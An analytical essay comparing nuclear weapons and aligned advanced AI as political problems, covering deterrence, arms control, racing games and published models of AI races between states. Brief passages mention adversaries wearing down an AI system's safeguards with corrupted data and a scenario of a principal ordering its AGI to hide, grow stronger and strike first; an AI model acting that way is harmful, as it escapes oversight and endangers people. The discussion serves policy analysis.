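# How nuclear weapons and aligned advanced AI differ as political problems

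## The nuclear order and the assumption that alignment is solved

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. No state has used one in war since. Nine countries now have them (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The nuclear order is scholars' term for the threats, treaties, inspections and command procedures that grew up around these arsenals.

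According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), people now compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons more than with anything else, though writers have also likened it to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". OpenAI, in a paper on international security, suggests that the closest parallel may be the early years of the Cold War. Advocates of regulation also draw on nuclear history when they call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes.

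Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI often mix two dangers. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody gave it, or it might do exactly as instructed for people who want to attack, threaten or rule others. Nuclear history offers little guidance on the first danger. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), points out that even the doomsday device of Cold War nightmares was a rudimentary object with no will of its own, and that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people. To see how far the nuclear precedent applies, it helps to assume that alignment is solved and consider only what people might do with AI.

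### What solved alignment removes and what it leaves

An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends. The principal is the person, company or government whose instructions the AI follows, and its aims may be bad. For example, a surveillance system that finds every dissident a dictator wants found is perfectly aligned under this definition.

Some writers reserve "aligned" for AI that holds good values of its own. In the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects AI that follows instructions to come first. He argues that the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of humanity's. He also thinks an instruction-following system will be easier to build than one with the right values, partly because its operators can still correct their mistakes.

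*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) separates the risk that AI systems develop misaligned goals from the risks of misuse by small actors, such as someone who wants a biological weapon, and by large ones, up to a totalitarian state that runs on AI. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, so he is writing about his own product. Assuming that alignment is solved removes the first risk but leaves both kinds of misuse.

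Two further conditions keep the first worry from coming back. Alignment must not reduce a system's performance. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on aligned AI and war, relays an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that if developers align a system by constraining it, a government in an arms race may loosen the constraints to get more out of it. Alignment must also hold under attack. Rehman warns that an enemy could wear down a system's safeguards by feeding it corrupted data. Nobody has AI that meets these conditions, but assuming them isolates the political problem.

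Even if alignment is solved, the risk of war remains. The Metasophist starts from a standard account by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, in which rational states fight when they don't expect overwhelming losses and can't reach a bargain that both can enforce. Aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could weaken both restraints. An attack through software can be precise and hard to detect, and copies of the attacker cost almost nothing. If neither side can detect the other's intrusions, neither can enforce a non-aggression pact. The essay nevertheless concludes that aligned AGI would not greatly raise the chance of war, because it may help defence more than attack, or because one state may become so powerful that no other dares to fight it. But such a state could coerce all the others, and the essay itself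 observes that holders of unchecked power have rarely been benign.

Herd is gloomier. He imagines a growing number of principals, each with an AGI that can improve itself, and asks how long it will be before one of them orders its AGI to hide, grow stronger and strike first. He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by attacking whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off at peace. He sees the nuclear standoff as similar, and humanity has survived it "so far", but with only nine participants. Both authors reason from scenarios rather than data. They disagree mainly about whether attack will beat defence and how many principals there will be, and solving alignment would not answer either question.

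Misuse and the seizure of power are the other problems that would remain if alignment were solved. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that a system which helps scientists synthesise drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and an aligned system would help whichever of them was its principal. A nuclear arsenal is of little use to a general who wants to take over his own capital, because he needs soldiers, police and clerks, who may refuse. AI that was aligned to him and could do their work would not refuse.

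Solving alignment would also leave ordinary human error in place, since an AI system that faithfully carries out a frightened leader's mistaken order is still aligned. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda attributes the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, more to misperception, poor communication and organisational failure than to the bomb itself.

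### Four checks on nuclear weapons

Panda attributes humanity's survival alongside the bomb to several structures that support one another: deterrence, negotiated limits on arsenals, a nonproliferation regime with inspections of nuclear material, and the American alliances. The alliances work largely through deterrence, since the United States promises to protect its allies with its own arsenal. Government command of the weapons should be added to the list, though Panda more or less takes it for granted. Each of these checks depends on some property of the weapon.

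Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each of two nuclear states can destroy the other, whoever strikes first. It requires both sides to have second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. An 80,000 Hours interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describes this capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. States protect it by making their forces hard to find and hard to disable all at once. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the American arsenal is spread across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, its locations are among the country's closest secrets, and the weapons are not on a network that an intruder could enter. Deterrence ultimately depends on the damage that a few surviving weapons can do. Panda recalls that the United States sent more than 300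 bombers to burn Tokyo in March 1945, and that one aircraft with one bomb obliterated Hiroshima that August. An attacker who destroys nine-tenths of a large arsenal may still lose its own cities, so a lead in numbers or quality adds little safety. Winter-Levy stresses that coercion, intense competition and even the risk of outright war persist under deterrence.

Treaties limit how many weapons the rivals build. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several, and all of them needed verification, a way for each side to check that the other was complying. Verification depends on being able to see and count the weapons. Long-range missiles, their silos, and the submarines that carry them are large, expensive and few, and they have no civilian use that could serve as cover. Missile tests are also hard to hide. A government can therefore agree to give up some of its missiles with a fair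 idea of whether its rival is doing the same.

Control of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, keeps other states from joining the nuclear powers. Secrecy could never have done this. Panda writes that Manhattan Project scientists understood before the first test that no essential secret would stop a determined state. Only two isotopes suit the core of a weapon, and to get them, a state must enrich uranium in centrifuges or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which takes an industrial plant. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) relies on this. Under the treaty, states without the bomb renounce it and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. This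 arrangement depends on the bomb needing a scarce material that, unlike a computer file, cannot be copied.

State command determines who may use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can order a launch, although Gibbons notes that some other nuclear states require more than one person. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites a definition of the American command system as the means "through which Presidential authority is exercised". Washington and Beijing have both pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Russia has been more ambiguous and, according to Rehman, reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that would pass launch authority downwards if a strike cut off the leadership. State command works because a warhead is inert until somebody in a chain of command acts, and because only states have ever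 owned one. Gibbons compares the president with the heads of AI companies, who also make decisions of enormous consequence as individuals. She notes that they differ from the president in that they release a product, and the harm comes later from whoever uses it maliciously.

The nuclear order is in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that the 2026 conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed outcome. The nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead. France, for example, announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. Experts also disagree about what kept the peace. Panda cautions that they have argued for decades over how deterrence works, what happens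 when more states get the bomb, and whether anyone can control escalation. The claim that these four checks worked is a reasonable inference, but it rests on the only nuclear age there has been.

Still, the inference yields a usable test, which is that a nuclear institution should carry over to aligned AI only as far as AI shares the property that made the institution work. Applying it means asking whether a state that has fallen behind in AI can still do ruinous harm to the leader, whether rivals can see and count what they agree to limit, whether AI depends on something scarce that nobody can copy, and whether governments alone decide on its use. Vermeer (2024) reasons similarly in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He thinks a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial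 resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that poses great risks but is easy to get, he looks to the governance of genetic engineering instead.

### The dispute over the analogy

Researchers have drawn nuclear lessons for AI for about a decade. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 of their works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that paired artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then followed up reference lists. She included only works that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, works that made no recommendations, and works that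 only called for existing treaties to cover military AI. A short critique dismissing the comparison would therefore probably not be among the 43, though Hatz cites several critics of this kind separately. Her count measures how much of this research exists, not what scholars think of the analogy.

She sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology and early attempts to govern it. Katja Grace, for instance, studied the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord traced how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that an AI developer should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will protect its lead. His advice assumes that alignment still needs work, but the finding that rivals stay close behind doesn't depend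 on that assumption.

Works on international security and strategy deal with races, deterrence and denying technology to others. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined a model of the nuclear security dilemma with models of patent races, and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result also assumes AI that can go wrong. A third body of work concerns international institutions and agreements. Its most common model is the IAEA, and verification is a constant concern. The rest covers domestic safety regulation and borrows from the licensing, liability law and incident reporting of nuclear power. If alignment were solved, much of this domestic literature would be unnecessary, since it deals largely with systems that fail or behave unpredictably, but most of the international literature would still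 apply.

The similarities Hatz collects from these works are that both technologies could transform the world, have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs, matter greatly to national strategy and could do harm on a global scale. Among the differences are that AI is intangible software, advances at unprecedented speed, is much harder to monitor and is led by private industry, whereas governments led early nuclear work. AI has also had no shock like Hiroshima to produce a consensus about its dangers. Nearly all the similarities concern what is at stake, while nearly all the differences concern the means of control. This would explain why the comparison persuades people who want to convey the size of the problem but irritates those who have to design inspections.

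Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It gives analysts concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, for saying precisely where AI differs. Past failures also serve as warnings. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, collapsed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a scheme to lock in American dominance, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Finally, serious people once proposed that nations hand their most dangerous technology to an international body, which makes a similar proposal for AI at least open to discussion.

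Kahn and Horowitz, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), think the nuclear comparison misleads policy. AI is useful across the whole economy, while fission matters chiefly for weapons. A few holders can deny everyone else plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no such input. AI's strategic value also rises gradually as its performance improves, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. In their account, the nonproliferation regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They expect governments that copy it to overestimate their power to stop the spread of AI. They also expect those governments to focus on weapons and to put effort into an "IAEA for AI" instead of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards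 for technologies that everybody already has. Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage. They set this possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven, but the boldest deterrence proposals in Hatz's review are meant to address it.

The dispute predates both texts. An article from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus favoured an agency like the IAEA for AI, while several nuclear specialists opposed it. Hatz replies to the sceptics that discovering a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. She is right about that, and Kahn and Horowitz illustrate it rather well by asking what export controls needed to work on uranium and finding that AI lacks it.

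But her answer does not resolve their complaint about attention. Hatz offers no evidence on whether officials who think in nuclear terms make better or worse decisions, and the official statements that Gibbons quotes are slogans about a new Manhattan Project, not careful uses of nuclear concepts. The Federation of American Scientists convened more than 60 specialists in February 2026 and, based on their discussion, called the analogy "informative and incomplete". Several of the specialists said the Manhattan Project version was especially harmful because it obscures the fact that the US government is not the main builder of these systems. The analogy seems to help people who examine which parts of it apply, but to mislead those who accept all of it.

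Klyman and Piliero hold that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work and that AI has no such lines. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees about nuclear work. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* she writes that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line lay, and that states settled on the instruments they could agree to, which were not always the most foolproof. On her account, political, legal and technical bargaining produced the line. This complicates any test that starts from a technology's properties, because AI's lack of a convenient property today does not prove that governments could never construct a substitute. Nuclear negotiators did, however, have the advantage of arguing over a substance that inspectors could weigh.

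## What states give up by holding back

Nuclear weapons are unusual in that states get most of the benefit without firing them. A warhead in a silo or submarine deters attack while it stays there, and firing it would mean deterrence had failed. A country with no warheads can run its farms, factories and hospitals as well as a country with thousands. Fission has one large civilian use, electricity, but the NPT lets states that renounce the bomb keep their reactors. Kahn and Horowitz point out in AI Frontiers that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy anyway.

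Restraint in arms can save money. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) cites a calculation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that one year of the world's military spending could have ended world poverty and raised spending on research and development by half, among other things. A state that renounced the bomb mainly gave up security, because it lost its own means of deterring a nuclear attack. Some states could accept that loss because the United States had promised to protect them.

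An AI system that nobody uses is worth very little to its owner. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it is useful across most of an economy. Even in armed forces, Kahn and Horowitz expect the most common uses to be things like decision support, not weapons. More than a billion people now use AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites a 2023 estimate that AI could eventually be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that annual investment would approach $200 billion by 2025. Investment has since far exceeded that forecast, and the largest American technology companies alone now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI.

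A state that gave up AI altogether would lose some of this value every day. Hardly anyone proposes that, and how much a state loses by holding back depends a great deal on what it holds back from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their compute (the processing power that specialised chips supply) between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In the paper's main scenario, a company that puts half its compute into stronger models takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it halves that share, this takes 22.1 months, and the share left for customers rises from 45 to 70 per cent. So a company can slow its research on stronger models while people make more use of what it has already built.

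*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal under which the United States and China would stop frontier AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, both countries could still use AI as capable as their best specialists. They would give up only what stronger systems might have added, but that could include medicines and industries nobody can yet describe. Governments that renounced nuclear weapons never had to weigh a loss of this kind.

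A state would give up more by restricting AI if alignment were solved. A hospital or bank that doesn't trust a system has to check its work or keep it away from anything important. If the system reliably did what its principal intended, it could take on much more work.

### Thresholds and gradual advantage

Kahn and Horowitz claim that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while an advantage in AI is a matter of degree. This difference also affects what states give up by holding back. To show how much one threshold can matter, they cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Natanz and Fordow, two Iranian nuclear sites. No government would bomb a neighbour to stop it from acquiring its first machine gun or power station, and in AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz put AI in the same class as these ordinary technologies.

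Nuclear restraint has a natural stopping place just short of building a bomb. A state that stops there knows what it has given up, and a state that cheats but gets only halfway to a bomb still has no weapon. With AI, each improvement brings some gain, so a state that holds back gives up benefits year after year, and no level of capability is an obvious place to stop. But gradual gains also make a rival's cheating easier to recover from. When a government discovers the cheating, it is somewhat behind but can try to catch up.

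The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a technology spreads through an economy matters more than who invents it. Katzke and Futerman draw on his work with Allan Dafoe, which compares AI with electricity. If AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier, because it can maintain rough military parity through its own development and adoption. On this view, adopting AI slowly would harm a state far more than coming second in research. A state might then accept a treaty that limited only the most advanced models, but it would not accept one that limited everyday use.

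Such a treaty might hold back one side more than the other, however. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on deploying existing ones widely. If so, a limit at the frontier would constrain the United States more. It is also unclear how far Ding's precedents apply, because steam engines and electric motors could not help engineers install them. AI that does its own engineering might spread through an economy much faster than electricity did, or its owner might keep it and use it to pull ahead.

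The main objection to treating AI advantage as continuous is that superintelligence might restore a threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from advocates of an AI race in order to test it, and set out what it requires. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very quickly, because otherwise rivals could keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which is itself a demanding condition.

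If both conditions held, AI would have a threshold, as the bomb does, but restraint would be harder. States that crossed the nuclear threshold late still got a deterrent. The first state across a superintelligence threshold might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The second state would then gain nothing comparable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds in a formal model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. In a related result, *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a treaty between equally capable countries holds only if a state that broke out of it would need a long lead to win decisively.

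### A racing game with and without solved alignment

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how alignment changes the incentive to race. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. If either state races, there is also a probability p of a disaster in which people lose control of an AI system, which lowers each state's payoff by 20.

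If a state expects its rival to hold back, it can hold back too and get 5, or race and expect 10 − 20p, so holding back is better if p is above 0.25. If it expects its rival to race, holding back gives it −20p and racing gives it 3 − 20p. Racing is then better by 3 points whatever p is, because the rival exposes it to the same risk of disaster either way. The table gives one state's expected payoff when p is 0.4 and when p is 0 because alignment is solved.

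| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold back, p = 0.4 | 5 | −8 |
| Race, p = 0.4 | 2 | −5 |
| Hold back, p = 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Race, p = 0 | 10 | 3 |

At p = 0.4 there are two stable outcomes. Either both states hold back or both race, and neither would want to change course alone. Each will do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a trust dilemma when the difficulty is mutual confidence. Below p = 0.25 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma of the kind Herd fears, in which racing is always the better choice. Solving alignment removes a shared danger that had made restraint worthwhile.

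Partial progress on alignment also raises how confident each state must be that the other will hold back. In this game, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 3/(20p − 2). This threshold is 50 per cent when p is 0.4 and 75 per cent when p is 0.3. When p is 0.25, a state is indifferent even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

The two states are not always better off with dangerous AI. If they trusted each other at p = 0.4, they would get 5 each, and solving alignment would reduce this to 3. But if they were already racing at p = 0.4, they would expect −5 each, and solving alignment would raise this by 8 points. Intermediate levels of danger are bad for both states. Just below p = 0.25, the danger is too small to stop the race but large enough that each side expects a payoff of about −2.

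The game also assumes that a race without accidents is worse for both sides than mutual restraint, at 3 points against 5. That was plausible for the bomb, since two larger arsenals cost more and need not make anyone safer, but it needs justification for a useful general-purpose technology. Two countries that hurried to develop aligned AI might both get better medicine and faster growth. If that were worth 7 to each, mutual racing would be the better outcome and there would be no dilemma. Abraham and colleagues consider a case of this kind in an appendix, where the shared cost of acceleration is negative, and dismiss it as implausible. But they have uncontrolled AI in mind, and the case is much less far-fetched for aligned AI.

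Gan's model of companies leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, three competing companies finish development in 18 months, whereas a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months. The rule slows them only to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment. If that risk were zero, delay would only postpone the companies' rewards, and they would have no joint reason to go slowly. With aligned AI, any case for mutual restraint between states has to rest on harms from the competition or from how AI is used.

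### What the published models find

Abraham and colleagues derive the same two games from a more general model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and gets A, while the other adopts the technology later and gets B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared loss, c.

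A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also bears the shared danger, c. When the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual acceleration is stable too. Ding's argument is a claim about B. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10 and x is 0.2. If latecomers get nothing, the gain from accelerating alone is 3. If they can adopt most of the technology and B is 8, the gain is only 0.6, and a much smaller shared danger will support restraint. But if c fell to zero, even a gain of 0.6 would make acceleration the best choice.

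The RAND authors also analyse a version that unfolds over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one. While they wait, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Call these returns C for each country when both hold back and F for a country that accelerates alone, and let q be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

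(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < q × (C − F).

A partly built bomb earns nothing, so for a nuclear programme C and F would both be close to zero, and the condition would be the same as in the single-round game. With AI, the faster developer probably sells better products along the way, which makes F larger than C and the right-hand side negative. The shared danger must then exceed the prize for being first by some margin. AI's value in daily use therefore makes restraint harder even before anyone has built AGI.

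If the countries can respond to each other's past choices, the threat of a permanent race may deter both from accelerating. Abraham and colleagues find that this works when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries are better off in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate. The second condition is doubtful with aligned AI, because both countries might do well out of a race, in which case the threat of one would deter neither.

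In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which one can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and ask how harmful a loss of control must be before states prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In an intermediate case, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If losing control did no harm, neither state would have a reason to pause. Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on the harm they perceive. Governments that wrongly believed alignment was solved would therefore have the same incentive to race, even though the danger remained.

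*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, works out when safety improvements raise the overall risk. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker and safer one. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by a smaller amount, which depends on the enmity between the two states. In an example with low enmity, where that amount is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster in each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above that level there is an outcome in which the state that is behind waits, and above about 20 per cent the leader can wait as well.

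The overall chance of disaster is therefore lowest when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous. The racing game above has the same feature just below p = 0.25. Stafford and colleagues' model has a counterpart to solved alignment, a maximum level of knowledge at which accidents and failed deployments are impossible. A state that reaches this level has no reason to wait, so it deploys the technology and wins the race.

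In these models, fear of a shared disaster can hold states back. The same is true of firms in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises: two firms keep racing when the risk is low, but not forever when it is high. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues instead that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that would strike everyone does not affect either side's decision, however large it is. On his account, a side that waits gives up the prize and is still unprotected, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. In the table, this amounts to looking only at the column in which the rival races. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice countries face before a race starts, while he studies their choice once it has started and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

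If Tan is right, the danger was not slowing a race that had already begun, so solving alignment would stop the race from being suicidal but would not speed it up. But his result depends on the danger being the same whatever a state does, and two careless projects could well be more dangerous than one. Suppose that in the racing game each racer has an independent 0.4 chance of causing the disaster. With two racers the chance rises to 0.64. A state whose rival is racing then expects −9.8 if it joins in and −8 if it does not, so the danger gives it a reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the changes that would alter their own game.

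There is some laboratory evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it also raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The participants were not running governments, and the risk fell on one player, whereas the models concern a disaster for everybody. Still, the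 result is a reason for caution about models in which states calmly compare the size of a danger with the size of a prize.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The leading American companies have not yet agreed on a slower pace either, despite the danger. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence that provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit the speed of development. Solving alignment would therefore remove little existing restraint. Its main effect would be to make a future agreement less likely, because fear of losing control might otherwise help to bring one about.

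### Shared dangers that would remain

Loss of control is only one of the dangers that could give states a reason for restraint. The shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model also covers misuse, such as amateurs using AI to make new weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, starts with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the stable outcome. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Root thinks cooperation could become possible once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation. Misuse and proliferation would remain even if alignment were solved.

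The dangers that remain after alignment is solved can sustain mutual restraint only if they are large enough. Suppose the 0.4 chance of disaster in the racing game consists of a 0.1 chance of losing control and a 0.3 chance of an equally damaging war or act of mass terrorism. Solving alignment then leaves 0.3, which is above the critical value of 0.25, so mutual restraint is still stable. If the two figures are swapped, only 0.1 is left and both states race. None of the published models estimates how the risk is split between loss of control and these other dangers.

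Katzke and Futerman make the strongest case that restraint would survive. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it risks war between great powers, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could destroy liberal democracy. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Racing would become the best reply to restraint only if the lone racer's payoff rose above 10. Katzke and Futerman don't say how much each danger lowers the payoffs, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether solving alignment would raise the lone racer's payoff that far.

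In their argument, the danger of war does not depend on misalignment. If superintelligence promises a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed rival may see the project as a threat to its survival and launch a preventive attack on the data centres. Solving alignment could even increase that fear, because the rival could no longer hope that the system would be too unreliable to use. But unlike an accident, an attack has to be chosen, so a government that doubts that its rival would dare to attack may discount the danger and race anyway.

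Misuse threatens both sides, as an accident would, but the risk depends less on how fast states develop AI. A state can develop a system quickly and still restrict who may use it, at least until someone steals or copies it. Fear of misuse is therefore a better argument for controlling access than for slowing the race.

Concentrated power is even harder to count as a shared danger. Katzke and Futerman observe that even if an AI system remains under control, the few people who control it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. They treat this as a harm to the state, and it would certainly harm the citizens. But a leader who expected to be one of the few might see it as a benefit of winning, and the leader decides whether to race. This danger can restrain a state only where legislatures, courts or voters have a real say in the decision.

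Solving alignment would also remove one reason to hurry. A state that expects its rival to deploy something unsafe may want to finish first to prevent the accident, and Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model. Their main results still hold when they remove the motive by assuming that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, because the desire to win is enough to make states take risks. This suggests that solving alignment would only partly relieve the pressure to hurry.

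How solving alignment would affect the case for racing depends on who the rival is. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead. Solving alignment would reduce the 10 per cent to zero, but the United States would still fear a Chinese superintelligence that worked perfectly, so the case for racing would get stronger. Between allies, solving alignment could weaken that case. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, since an American victory would not be a catastrophe for Britain. An American accident might be, so Britain would have one less reason to hurry if American systems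 were safe.

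## Whether aligned AI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability

What a state can win in an AI race depends on whether the loser keeps a working nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider both cases. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, because attacking a nuclear rival would still put the winner's own cities at risk. If AGI lets one country disable every other arsenal, that country could demand tribute or annex territory. Its rivals would take desperate risks to prevent this, so Goldstein and Salib regard the loss of deterrence as a grave danger no matter who wins.

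Some models of the AI race assume that aligned AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. In Tan's model, a state that obtains AGI aligned to it dominates its rival in every domain, and the rival has no second strike. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage D. If the attacker loses little by launching the strike, striking is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds D × (1 − π)/π. At even odds the prize must exceed D, and as π approaches zero the required prize grows without limit. Much of the debate about AI and deterrence concerns how far AI could raise π.

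### Why the stronger state cannot simply win

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the bomb was revolutionary not only because of its power, but also because a state could use it to destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Before nuclear weapons, an army generally had to defeat the opposing army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the civilians behind it.

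James Fearon, a political scientist, builds on this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. It would be almost helpless against a determined major power without the bomb or a committed ally, but the bomb makes it fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

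Fearon compares conflict between major powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. Between nuclear states, conflict becomes an auction in which each side bids by taking risks. Each can raise the danger of nuclear war, or use a few weapons, until the other decides the dispute isn't worth the risk. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. For example, Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

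AI would make a state richer and its army better, which helps in a contest of strength but much less in a nuclear standoff, where the outcome depends more on how much each side is willing to risk. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still struggle to coerce it.

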